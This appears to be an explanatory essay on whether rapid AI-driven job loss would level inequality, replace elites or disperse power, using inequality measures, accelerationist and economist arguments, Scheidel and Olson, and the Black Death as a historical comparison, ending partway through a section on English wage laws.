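# Would abrupt AI-driven economic disruption disperse power or entrench incumbents?

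## What would it mean for an AI shock to disperse power?

An economic shock is a large, fast event that changes an economy or a state before people and institutions can adapt. Historians and economists have studied at length who gained or lost wealth and power in epidemics, revolutions, wars and financial crashes. Artificial intelligence (AI) may produce another such shock. AI systems already do some of the writing, programming and analysis that people are paid to do. If they took over much of this work within a few years, wages, profits, tax revenues and political influence would shift. Some people expect that shift to break up existing hierarchies, while others expect it to strengthen those at the top.

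Incumbents are the people, families, firms and officials who hold wealth or power when a shock arrives. Four overlapping groups have the most at stake in an AI shock. Owners of capital hold shares, land, buildings and machines. Large firms have the customers, data and cash to adopt AI early. Professionals such as lawyers, doctors and engineers owe their income and standing to skills that take years to learn. Officials run ministries, courts, police forces and armies. A shock could affect these groups differently. For example, software that drafts contracts cheaply could cut a law partner's income while raising the profits of the company that supplies it. Entrenchment means that incumbents end up with a larger or more secure position than before.

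### Levelling, elite turnover and dispersal of power

The claim that a shock "broke up the hierarchy" can mean any of three things. Levelling is a fall in the inequality of income or wealth, whoever ends up at the top. Elite turnover means that new people or families replace those at the top, whether or not inequality falls. Dispersal of power is a lasting increase in the number of people who can influence or block decisions that affect them. A shock can cause one of these without the others.

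Suppose a village of ten households has 100 units of wealth before a shock. One household owns 55 and the other nine own 5 each, and all ten settle their common affairs by vote.

In outcome A, the rich household keeps 28 units and the others hold 8 each. Inequality has fallen a lot, but the same household is still the richest, with three and a half times as much as any other. In outcome B, a different household ends up with the 55 units and the old rich household drops to 5, while the other eight have the same amount as before. In outcome C, every household owns 10 units, but one party has abolished the vote and makes all the decisions.

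| | Richest household | Each other household | Gini index | Share of the richest tenth | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 55 | 5 | 0.45 | 55% | All, by vote |
| Outcome A | 28 (same family) | 8 | 0.18 | 28% | All, by vote |
| Outcome B | 55 (new family) | 5 | 0.45 | 55% | All, by vote |
| Outcome C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10% | One party |

None of these endings disperses power. It would disperse in a village where the rich household alone set the taxes until a shock forced it to give the other nine a vote. Ten households would then influence a decision that one used to make, even if the rich one still owned its 55 units. The change would also have to last, so a vote that the rich household withdrew two years later, once the emergency had passed, would be only a temporary concession.

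Levelling can happen without making anyone better off. If a war destroyed 37.5 of the rich household's 55 units and left the others with their 5, the Gini index would drop to 0.18, the same as in outcome A.

An AI economy could also level incomes without dispersing power. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider a world in which AI performs every essential task, the state taxes capital income at close to 100%, and everyone receives an equal share of the proceeds. Incomes converge, but a narrow group still owns the machines. The economists add that these owners would have an incentive to lobby for the payments to grow more slowly than their capital revenue. Everyone else would be living on a tax that the owners also had the means to weaken.

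Wide use of a technology is also a poor guide to who holds power. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and AI all spread quickly among the public, while production stays with a few companies because large scale gives them an advantage. Someone with a capable AI model on their phone can do more than before, but has gained no say over the model's price or rules, or over whether the company withdraws it.

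The outcomes do affect one another. Bell and Korinek (2024) argue in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that high inequality weakens democratic institutions by increasing elite influence and corruption and by feeding populism and discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality through policy, so inequality grows further. They think this loop could accelerate rapidly after a shock such as AI displacing workers on a large scale. If they are right, levelling and dispersal will often rise and fall together in democracies. Outcome C is still possible, though, and a country could also extend the vote while the distribution of wealth stays the same.

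### What the Gini index, top shares and the labour share measure

The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the income gap between two people who meet by chance, averaged over all possible pairs and divided by twice the mean income.

There are 100 ways to draw two households from the village in order, if the same household can be drawn twice. In 18 of them, one household is the rich one and the other is poorer, a gap of 50 units. The gap is zero in the other 82, so the average is 9. The Gini index is the average gap divided by twice the mean wealth, which is 10, so the index is 0.45. In outcome A the gap shrinks to 20, the average to 3.6 and the index to 0.18. The same index can be calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the poorest 10%,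 20% and so on. It is the area between that curve and the straight line of perfect equality, as a fraction of the whole area under the line.

The calculation ignores who holds which share, so outcome B leaves the index at 0.45. Our World in Data points out that the Gini index also responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than to changes at the very top. In both the United States and Uruguay, the income share of the richest 1% changed much more in relative terms than the index did. If the gains from AI went to a few thousand shareholders and founders, the index could be slow to reflect it.

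A top share is the fraction of all income or wealth that the richest group holds, usually the richest 1% or 10%. It is easy to understand. The village's top tenth, for example, held 55% before the shock and 28% in outcome A. But a top share doesn't show how the rest is divided or, like the Gini index, who holds what. Ownership also doesn't determine control, since a founder with special voting shares can run a company while owning a modest part of it.

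With either measure, the result depends a good deal on what the researcher chooses to count. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite Gini figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

The gap between those numbers explains the interest in the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Each person can sell only their own labour, so the ability to earn wages is spread fairly widely, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Suppose the ten households earn equal wages and draw capital income in proportion to their original wealth. With a labour share of two-thirds, the rich household receives 25% of all income and the Gini index for income is 0.15. If AI cuts the labour share to one-third, the rich household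 receives 40% and the index doubles to 0.30. This happens even though no wealth has changed hands, because more of the income now goes to capital, and one household owns most of it.

The labour share is still a crude measure. It counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and a retired teacher's dividends as capital income. If every household owned an equal amount of capital, the labour share could fall to zero without inequality rising. None of the three measures covers political power. Assessing that requires asking who can vote, strike, sue, start a rival firm or refuse an order, and whether they can still do so ten years later.

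### When an AI shock counts as abrupt

An AI shock is abrupt when AI replaces work faster than workers can move, institutions can respond or new firms can form. Because this definition compares speeds, no fixed number of years makes a shock abrupt. Makrehchi proposes a similar rough test, in which AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, but more likely breaks with that pattern if it overwhelms them within months.

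*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how the pace of automation affects displaced workers, holding fixed the amount of work that AI eventually automates. In the model, these workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited places. They get through at the normal rate until the queue exceeds the system's capacity. Then people have to wait, and some leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement. Those who do finish retraining arrive in a bunch, which temporarily pushes down wages in the jobs that absorb them and makes waiting even less attractive.

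Levy Yeyati uses a calibrated model to compare two transitions that eventually automate the same jobs at different speeds. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. At its peak, the slow transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year, and the fast one about 8.7%. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slow transition to 26% in the fast one. These results depend on how many retraining places a country has and how quickly it can add more.

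Gradual progress in AI can still disrupt the labour market abruptly. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), some firms employ only people and others use only machines, and a small further improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms all at once. In this model, unemployment may climb slowly before it spikes. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects change to take years and probably decades across the whole economy, but sometimes to happen quickly within a single occupation.

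AI capabilities are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR also measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time and how long that length takes to double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked this analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

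AI's performance has improved more steadily across broader office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to grade AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose on short and long tasks alike, with little sign of sudden jumps, and the researchers conclude that governments still have time to prepare. Levy Yeyati notes that workplaces have also adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers.

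AI has not led to mass unemployment so far. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*), though *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead. Berger reserves the term "persistent mass unemployment" for something at least as bad as 2009–13 that lasts longer, and by that standard the abrupt AI shock is still hypothetical.

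### How far history can inform a forecast

Nobody has lived through such a shock, so forecasters compare it with other events. The weak form of this argument is that a great disruption once reduced inequality, so AI, which will also be a great disruption, will reduce it too. A stronger argument requires identifying how the earlier disruption reduced inequality and which conditions made that possible, then checking whether AI would reproduce those conditions.

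If wages rise after an epidemic kills a large part of the workforce, a plausible mechanism is scarcity, since landlords and employers must compete for the remaining workers. One condition is that workers can leave for a better offer. AI would instead make workers less scarce by adding substitutes for them. The epidemic is still worth studying because it shows how bargaining power depends on scarcity and on the freedom to leave, but its result cannot simply be applied to AI.

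The outcome we measure matters as much as the event we study. Makrehchi lists writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian exchange, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet, and observes that societies eventually absorbed each of them into new norms and institutions. This offers some comfort to anyone who fears a total loss of control, but it leaves open who ran the new institutions, since a society can also absorb a shock by entrenching its incumbents.

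In every historical case, including steam engines, tractors and computers, some essential tasks still needed people. AI might change that. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, as long as such tasks remain, human work stays scarce and valuable, and the labour share settles at some positive level however much AI improves. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, the labour share heads towards zero. The historical evidence therefore bears directly on a shock that automates a third of work, but only loosely on one that automates nearly everything.

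The historical record also has more ordinary defects. Large shocks are few, and each combines several causes. A world war brings destruction, inflation, conscription and new taxes at once, so no one can cleanly attribute the levelling to any one of them. Wealth figures from before modern tax records rest on scattered wills and land registers. Dramatic cases also attract more study than crises that left the same families in place, which may make upheaval look more transformative than it usually is. Any forecast based on this evidence has to be conditional. Past concessions are relevant evidence if displaced workers can still withhold something that owners or rulers need. Otherwise, concessions that employers made because labour was scarce give little reason to expect new ones.

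## Why do some people expect rapid AI job loss to flatten hierarchies?

Few writers make the whole argument that sudden AI job loss would flatten hierarchies, but several make parts of it. One predicts that graduates will lose ground to tradespeople, another that everyone will have powerful tools, and another that only a huge shock makes governments generous. Some of these ideas belong to accelerationism, a family of views holding that societies should speed up technological or economic disruption. Left-wing accelerationists want automation to free people from dependence on employers. Pro-market accelerationists mostly want growth, and it's easy to credit them with predictions about equality that they never made.

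### Left accelerationism

In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), the political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek took the automation of "intellectual labour" as a sign that capitalism would soon fail to maintain living standards even for the former middle classes of rich countries. They wanted the left to take over the infrastructure that capitalism had built and run it for common ends rather than smash it.

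Williams and Srnicek's manifesto briefly criticises the philosopher Nick Land, who, in their reading, believed that capitalist speed alone could bring about a technological singularity. They replied that an economy can keep speeding up while its basic rules stay the same. They wrote that technology was necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". They also thought it naive to expect people to invent a new economic system spontaneously after a revolution. They argued that the left would first have to develop its own economic ideas and institutions, bring the media closer to popular control, and unite scattered, insecure workers into a class that could act together.

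In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams (2015) turned this into a list of demands, beginning with full automation. Because employers keep using people wherever they cost less than machines, they proposed higher minimum wages and public investment to encourage automation. They cited estimates that machines could take over 47% to 80% of existing jobs, and treated that range as the outer limit of a political project, not as a forecast. They also demanded a universal basic income and a shorter working week with no cut in pay, preferably through a three-day weekend. Their last demand, quoted in The Pensive Quill (2016), was "the diminishment of the work ethic".

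The basic income is the part of the plan that would shift power. Someone who needs wages to eat has little choice but to accept an employer's terms. A guaranteed income large enough to live on would let that person refuse a bad job, so employers would have fewer desperate applicants and would have to offer more. Srnicek and Williams conclude that a basic income "overturns the asymmetry of power" between labour and capital. For this to work, they say, the payment has to cover living costs, go to everyone and come on top of the welfare state. If it were too small, it would merely subsidise businesses, and if it replaced public services, it would turn them into private markets.

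Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work, doubts that the labour market would survive a generous basic income. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she asks who would police the streets or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. Srnicek and Williams propose much less, enough to live on, but they do want people to be able to turn down work. Unpopular jobs would then have to be better paid or done by machines.

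Left accelerationists expect job loss to level incomes only if a political movement wins a basic income and a shorter working week while workers still have some leverage. *Inventing the Future* describes how job loss can otherwise have the opposite effect, since wages fall and employers can treat staff worse when many people are looking for work.

The programme also doesn't guarantee that power would disperse. The manifesto defends secrecy and "verticality" as sometimes useful in politics, and defines democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, rather than by votes and assemblies. It calls for any central authority to stay under collective control but doesn't explain how people would enforce this. Without reliable enforcement, the programme could end like outcome C in the village, with equal incomes and one party making the decisions.

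### Effective accelerationism and wide access to AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a pro-market movement that took shape online in 2022. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared that July in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", whom Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* identifies as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The *Notes* describe capitalism as a form of intelligence. They argue that when firms, states and other groups compete for resources, the resources tend to flow to the groups most useful to civilisation. They also argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety that lets it adapt.

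At most, this is an argument for elite turnover, in which competition would keep displacing groups that had stopped adapting. The *Notes* treat hierarchies of information and control as part of how a civilisation thinks. They ask only that these hierarchies keep changing, and do not predict that job loss will reduce inequality. The movement does promote AI as a great social equaliser, according to Recall's *Guillaume Verdon* (2023), a summary of Verdon's interview with Fridman, but believing that a tool helps its users equally is different from expecting unemployment to reduce inequality. Accelerationists also disagree about who would control the tools. In April 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on concentrated power and how open-source AI would affect who benefits (a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026)).

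The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that AI will reach everyone in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023). He reasons that a company earns more by selling a technology to the whole world than by keeping it to itself, so companies cut prices until nearly everyone can afford the product, as they did with radios, computers and mobile phones. He expects competition between AI companies to leave most of the value with their customers. He adds that inequality comes mainly from sectors that resist new technology, such as housing, education and health care.

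If customers do capture most of the value, AI could raise living standards a great deal and let a person without money or connections do work that used to require a law firm or an engineering team. But Andreessen's main example, Tesla, shows that a product can spread widely while still concentrating wealth. He recalls that Tesla planned to sell an expensive sports car first and use the proceeds to develop cheaper cars. That plan got electric cars to many more people and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. Makrehchi's distinction between wide use and concentrated production applies to cars as well as to software.

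Andreessen also rejects the premise that AI will destroy jobs on a large scale. He thinks that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work, and that more productive workers earn more. In June 2026 he told Michael Malice in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) that he still expected AI to expand human capability rather than replace it. His essay therefore supports the idea that cheap tools will spread, but not the idea that mass unemployment would flatten hierarchies.

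### Alex Karp on graduates and tradespeople

In March 2026, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI "disrupts humanities trained, largely Democratic voters" and reduces their economic power, while increasing the economic power of vocationally trained, working-class and often male voters. *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026) also reports his remarks at Davos that January, where he said that a philosophy degree from an elite school would be hard to market. He expected more than enough jobs for other people, especially those with vocational training, and gave the example of battery technicians, whom a company can quickly train for different work.

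Gizmodo printed a longer version of the CNBC quotation, in which Karp moves directly from disrupting a group's economic power to disrupting its political power. Columnist Will Bunch took this as a statement of what the technology industry wants, but he conceded in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech says the quiet part out loud* that Karp had framed it more as a prediction than an endorsement.

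The economic half of the prediction has some support. Kinder told Platformer that people who could do their jobs "locked in a closet with a computer" would probably be in trouble eventually. These same people had been the safest during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) contrasts Karp's view with a 2024 remark by Peter Thiel, who founded Palantir with him, that AI looked worse for "the math people than the word people". The two men disagree about which graduates will suffer, but both expect AI to hurt people whose position depends on years of education.

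Karp's prediction is still narrower than a claim that hierarchies will flatten. He describes a transfer from one group of workers to another, and he doesn't count the owners of AI companies among the losers. Many humanities graduates aren't near the top of the hierarchy. If a school librarian loses her job to software, the income gap between her and the software's owners could widen.

Losing jobs would not necessarily flatten political hierarchies, because people can keep their political influence when they lose their work. A copywriter who loses her job still has her vote, her contacts and her ability to organise a campaign. She may even use them more if the historian Peter Turchin is right that educated people who can't get the positions they trained for drive political unrest.

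### The argument for a sudden shock

Ezra Klein, a columnist for *The New York Times*, has suggested that losing 80 million American jobs might be easier to handle than losing 8 million. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, Klein (2026) argues that people tend to blame the unemployed when unemployment is limited. If the jobless rate among marketers or truckers tripled, he expects the government would offer them a few months of benefits and some retraining that doesn't work, but it might do more if all of them lost their jobs.

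Klein compares two earlier shocks. The United States lost around 2 million jobs to competition from China, by the best estimates he knows. That was a small number for an economy in which about 5 million people start a job each month, but the losses devastated particular towns, and the country did very little for them. Covid-19 hit so many people at once that blaming them made no sense, and the government built an unprecedented system of income support. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also points to the pandemic in Pitchfork Economics' *AI Job Loss Is Real. The Catastrophe Is Optional*. The American economy lost 22.5 million jobs in the pandemic's first five weeks, more than in any single estimate of AI job losses that Edwards had seen, and a strong public response helped workers through it.

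Klein thinks mass unemployment is unlikely and doesn't recommend it, but his argument challenges the usual assumption that slower automation is safer. In Levy Yeyati's model, faster automation pushes more displaced workers out of the labour force for good because retraining places run short. Klein would reply that a large enough shock changes how much help a government is willing to provide. A model of retraining queues can't resolve this disagreement because it is partly about politics.

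Karp's warnings suggest that some AI executives take the danger of forced redistribution seriously. He told Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) that AI could lead to dysfunction and even violence if its benefits didn't reach workers at all levels. In March 2026 he warned an audience of technologists that taking everyone's white-collar job while failing the military would lead the government to nationalise their technology. Three months later, Fortune (2026) quoted him telling companies that those who boasted of firing two-thirds of their staff thanks to AI might as well sign up for "the Bernie Sanders manifesto". Executives who expect forced redistribution can also lobby against it, or concede just enough to prevent it. And nationalisation would move control from shareholders to the state, which might concentrate it further.

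### Scheidel on violent levelling

Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford University, provides the best-known scholarly support for the idea that only upheaval reduces inequality. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he surveys evidence from the Stone Age to the present and argues that in stable times inequality has usually risen or stayed high. Only four kinds of event have greatly reduced it, in his view, and each did so in its own way:

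- **Mass-mobilisation war.** Governments that conscripted millions of people also taxed the rich heavily and controlled prices and rents, while bombing and inflation destroyed fortunes.
- **Transformative revolution.** Revolutionaries, above all the communists of the 20th century, seized land and businesses and often killed or expelled the owners.
- **State collapse.** The rich lost the offices, tax revenues and armed protection on which their wealth depended. Almost everyone became poorer, but the rich had further to fall.
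- **Plague.** Epidemics killed so many workers that wages rose and land lost value.

Scheidel also considers whether gentler means can reduce inequality, including land reform, debt relief, financial crises, democracy and education. He concludes that they have seldom had comparable effects without violence or the threat of it. Guido Alfani, an economic historian, disputes even the rule that plagues reduce inequality, because later epidemics in Europe often did not.

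Even if Scheidel is right that large falls in inequality have required catastrophes, an AI shock wouldn't necessarily reduce inequality. Plenty of wars and famines have left the rich richer. His four mechanisms also work through death, destruction, seizure or the breakdown of government, and a wave of layoffs in a peaceful country involves none of these. Job loss would leave the shares and land of the wealthy intact, and if profits rose, the shares would be worth more.

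Scheidel writes about material inequality, so his thesis alone doesn't support any claim about political power. The communist revolutions, for example, levelled incomes but concentrated authority. Someone who hopes AI will give ordinary people more say needs a different theory, and the economist Mancur Olson comes closer to offering one.

### How upheaval breaks up interest groups

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson tried to explain why some rich economies slow down. He started with a problem he had analysed in the 1960s: when a group lobbies successfully for a higher price or a new tariff, everyone in the industry benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Five steelmakers can overcome this problem because each gains a lot and can see whether the others are contributing, but millions of steel buyers mostly can't. Large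 groups such as unions and professional bodies can organise if they are able to reward members or penalise outsiders, for instance by controlling who may practise a trade.

Organising takes time even then, so a country accumulates more of these groups the longer it stays stable. They also have little reason to care about the damage they do. If an industry's members receive 1% of national income, they bear about 1% of any loss to the whole economy, so a tariff that brings them $1 million is worth having for them unless it costs the country more than $100 million. As such groups multiply, they slow the adoption of new technology, keep out competitors and make laws more complicated. Olson thought this tended to favour the better-off, since the poor and the unemployed are the hardest to organise.

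Upheaval can destroy the groups. Olson's main examples were West Germany and Japan. The Nazi government and Japan's military rulers abolished independent unions before and during the Second World War. After the war, the Allied occupiers acted against German cartels and broke up the *zaibatsu*, the family-controlled conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry. Both economies then grew very fast. Britain, which was neither defeated nor occupied, kept its dense network of unions and trade associations and grew slowly.

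West German workers also organised differently after the war, forming a few unions that each covered a whole industry. Olson called such organisations "encompassing". If an organisation's members receive half of national income, they bear half of any loss to the country, so the organisation would reject a measure that brought them $1 million but cost the country more than $2 million.

Catch-up growth could also explain the two recoveries. Both countries had ruined factories, skilled workers and a large technological gap to close with the United States, and economies in that position tend to grow fast whatever happens to their lobbies. Germany had also gone through defeat, revolution and hyperinflation after 1918 without a comparable boom. Olson's theory can accommodate that case, because German unions and cartels survived those years, but this implies that a general crisis isn't enough unless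 it destroys such organisations.

Economists have tested the theory on larger samples, with mixed results. Kwang Choi (1983) scored 18 rich countries on how long interest groups had been able to accumulate, and found that countries with higher scores grew more slowly. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) used surveys of membership in unions, parties and professional associations in 29 market economies, and found no clear evidence that membership harmed growth. Jac Heckelman (2007) reviewed 25 years of such studies and judged that they supported Olson more often than not. The theory is hard to test partly because few countries record how strong their lobbies are. Researchers often use a country's years of political stability as a substitute, but stability could affect growth for other reasons.

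All of these tests concern growth, so even a clear success would be little evidence that the people at the bottom gained influence. AI job loss also seems likely to weaken unions more than the groups that protect incumbents. Unions would shrink as their members lost their jobs. A medical licensing board, however, has legal powers that don't depend on how much work there is, and the trade association of a booming AI industry would have more money. Olson's mechanism would favour newcomers only if the shock weakened the groups that protect incumbents more than it weakened other groups.

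### The four premises behind the case

The case for flattening rests on four premises. Different people support each one, and none leads to all three outcomes: levelling, elite turnover and dispersal of power.

| Premise | Support | What it could bring about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses fall on people now near the top | Karp and Kinder on educated and computer-based workers | A smaller gap between professionals and other workers | Who receives the money that employers save |
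| Incumbents' assets and positions lose value | Scheidel on wealth, Olson on protected positions | Levelling and elite turnover | Whether anything but force or state collapse has this effect |
| Cheap AI tools spread to everyone | Andreessen on prices and competition | Higher living standards and more rivals for established firms | Who owns and controls the tools |
| A sudden shock forces redistribution that a slow one would not | Klein and Edwards on Covid-19 | Levelling through taxes and payments | Whether the help lasts, and who can withdraw it |

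Losses among professionals aren't enough to flatten a hierarchy. Imagine ten people with a total income of 100 units. An owner receives 35, two professionals receive 15 each, and seven other workers receive 5 each, so the Gini index is 0.39. AI then does the professionals' work so cheaply that their incomes fall to 5 each, which frees 20 units. If the owner keeps all of the savings, her income rises to 55 and the index to 0.45. If competition passes the savings on equally to all ten people through lower prices, the owner has the equivalent of 37 and everyone else 7, and the index falls to 0.27. The professionals lose in both cases, and the owner's share of the total rises slightly even in the second.

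The premises are much stronger together. The professionals' losses would benefit people below them only if competition made firms pass on the savings or a government taxed those savings. Incumbents who had lost part of their wealth would find it harder to resist the tax. But the same shock could raise the value of incumbents' assets by making labour cheaper, giving the people with the most to lose from redistribution more money to oppose it.

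Cheap tools and emergency payments wouldn't disperse power by themselves. Williams and Srnicek recognized this in 2013, so they made rebuilding workers' collective power one of their goals rather than expecting technology to restore it.

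## Why did the Black Death reduce inequality in some places and tighten serfdom in others?

The Black Death, an outbreak of plague, reached Europe in late 1347 and had killed about half the people of Europe and the Mediterranean by 1352. It left fields, houses and tools intact, so it is an unusually clean test of what happens when workers suddenly become scarce. Wealth became more equal across much of western and central Europe, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tightened serfdom, which tied peasants to an estate and forced them to work for its owner.

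The plague made workers scarcer, which gave them a sudden advantage, but only some of them managed to use it. AI, by contrast, would make workers less scarce.

### How much wealth inequality fell

Much of the evidence comes from the *estimi*, property-tax registers that Italian towns and villages kept for centuries, and from similar records in France and Germany. *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times* (Guido Alfani, 2022) compiles Gini indexes of wealth from these sources.

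| Place | Before or around the plague | After the plague | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prato (Tuscany) | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) | 0.743 (1402) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta (Tuscany) | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) | Below the old peak until the 18th century |
| Toulouse (France) | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) | |
| Albi (France) | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) | |
| Esslingen (Germany) | 0.755 (c. 1350) | 0.657 (1400) | 0.627 (1450) |
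| Munich (Germany) | 0.747 (1350) | 0.659 (1400) | 0.605 (1450) |

Inequality in Prato fell by almost a third and stayed low until the 1370s, when it began to climb again. By 1402 it had passed its pre-plague level, though it later settled somewhat below it. Inequality hardly changed in Albi, but in the German cities and in Piedmont, in north-western Italy, it kept falling for about a century.

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) cites an estimate that the richest tenth of Europeans held 65–70% of wealth in the early 14th century and about 50% by 1450. The estimate rests mainly on evidence from two Italian states.

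Historians know less about incomes. One reconstruction puts England's Gini index for income at 0.33 in both 1290 and 1381, while a rival estimate of 0.367 for 1290 would imply a modest fall. But poorer households gained. In an article for the Economics Observatory, Alfani reports that the share of English households too poor to afford a basic but respectable standard of living fell from 41% to 22% between those years.

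The plague also shrank the English elite. According to Jedwab and colleagues, the number of great lords fell from 200 in 1300 to 60 in 1500, and the number of knights and esquires from 3,000 to 1,300. The population fell proportionally less, from about 5 million to 3 million. Many noble families died out for lack of heirs, and some of the gentry fell in status, but the great lords who survived mostly kept their standing on smaller incomes. Levelling and some elite turnover therefore happened together, but large landowners remained at the top.

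### Scarce workers and divided estates

Landlords and employers had to compete for the workers who survived, so wages eventually rose, though not everywhere at once. In England, prices rose 27% between 1348 and 1350 and real wages fell about 20%, as harvests rotted and building work stopped. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose 87% over the same two years. English wages then climbed until the mid-15th century. The gap between skilled and unskilled pay also narrowed across much of Europe, which made incomes from work more equal.

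Jedwab and colleagues warn against treating these figures as what a typical family earned. The figures are rates of pay, not yearly incomes, and come mostly from large building sites and large farms. The historian John Hatcher doubts that an ordinary farm labourer could find anything like 250 days of work a year at the high published rates.

Higher pay alone would have done little to change the distribution of land and houses, and inheritance did more. In most of Europe at the time, a dead owner's property was divided equally among several heirs. The plague caused a huge number of these divisions within a few years, which broke up large estates. It also left many people with fields they couldn't work or houses they didn't want, and they sold them. Labourers with higher wages were looking to buy just as property became cheap, and some became owners for the first time. The new owners then also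 collected income from their property and could save to buy more.

### A model of land and labour

Alfani uses a simple model to explain the change in incomes. Suppose an economy produces everything with land and labour:

Y = A·R^α·L^β, with α + β = 1

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, R is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponents α and β measure how much land and labour each contribute. If employers compete freely, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a unit of land earns what one more unit would add. Taking the derivatives of Y gives the wage, w = βY/L, and the rent, r = αY/R. Dividing one by the other gives:

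r/w = (α/β)·(L/R)

The amount of land stays fixed in the short run, so the ratio of rents to wages rises and falls with the number of workers. Wealthy people own most of the land and nearly everyone can work, so income inequality usually falls when that ratio falls.

With α = β = 0.5, A = 1, and 100 units each of land and labour, output is 100 and the wage and rent are both 0.50. If half the workers die, output falls to the square root of 100 × 50, or about 70.7. The wage rises 41% to 0.71, which is half of that output divided among 50 workers. The rent falls 29% to 0.35, which is the other half divided by 100 units of land.

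Workers as a group still receive half of all output, as before, but half as many people now share it. Whether the economy becomes more equal therefore also depends on how many people share the rents. If ten landlords each own ten units of land before the plague, each earns 5, ten times a worker's wage. If five of them die and the other five inherit everything, each survivor earns 7.1, which is still ten times the new wage. If the land instead passes to enough heirs that ten people own ten units each, a landlord earns 3.5, only five times the wage. In this example, scarce labour narrows the gap between landlords and workers only if the surviving landlords don't inherit all the land of those who died.

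### The same model with machine workers

The model also covers an increase in labour. If the original 100 workers return and are joined by 100 units of machine labour that can do every job as well as people can, the economy has 200 units of labour and 100 of land, and output rises to 141. The wage falls by 29% to 0.35, and the rent rises by 41% to 0.71. Human workers' share of output drops from 50% to 25%, because machines now do half the work and their owners collect the pay for it.

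| | Output | Wage | Rent | Human workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Half the workers die | 71 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 100 machine workers arrive | 141 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 25% |
| AI makes everything 41% more productive but replaces no one | 141 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 100 machine workers arrive and land or capital doubles | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

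If the landowners also own the machines, their income more than doubles, from 50 to 106, while the total paid to human workers falls from 50 to 35. The economy is richer overall, so a tax of about 14% on the owners' income would restore what the workers lost, but the model includes no mechanism that would make the owners agree to it.

Everyone in this example still has a job, but at lower pay. If a law kept the wage at 0.50, employers would want only 100 units of labour in total, and the machines could supply all of it.

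This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that AI replaces people perfectly. If it made workers and land more productive without replacing anyone, output could rise by the same 41% and wages would rise with it. Real AI systems do some of both, and the balance may differ between occupations. The second is that the amount of land is fixed. That was roughly true of medieval farmland, but a modern economy can build more factories, power stations and computers. If capital doubled alongside the labour supply, wages would return to 0.50. Human workers would still receive only a quarter of output, and their pay would rise above its old level only if capital grew faster than the machine workforce.

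The model also assumes that a worker who is worth more gets paid more. Medieval landlords tried hard to prevent that.

### How English landlords lost control of wages

The English government capped wages in 1349, within a year of the plague's arrival. France passed its own law in 1351. Florence let wages rise in the city but not in the countryside, where it fined labourers who left their farms to look for better work. Jedwab and colleagues find that the English law worked well in the 1350s and less well after that.

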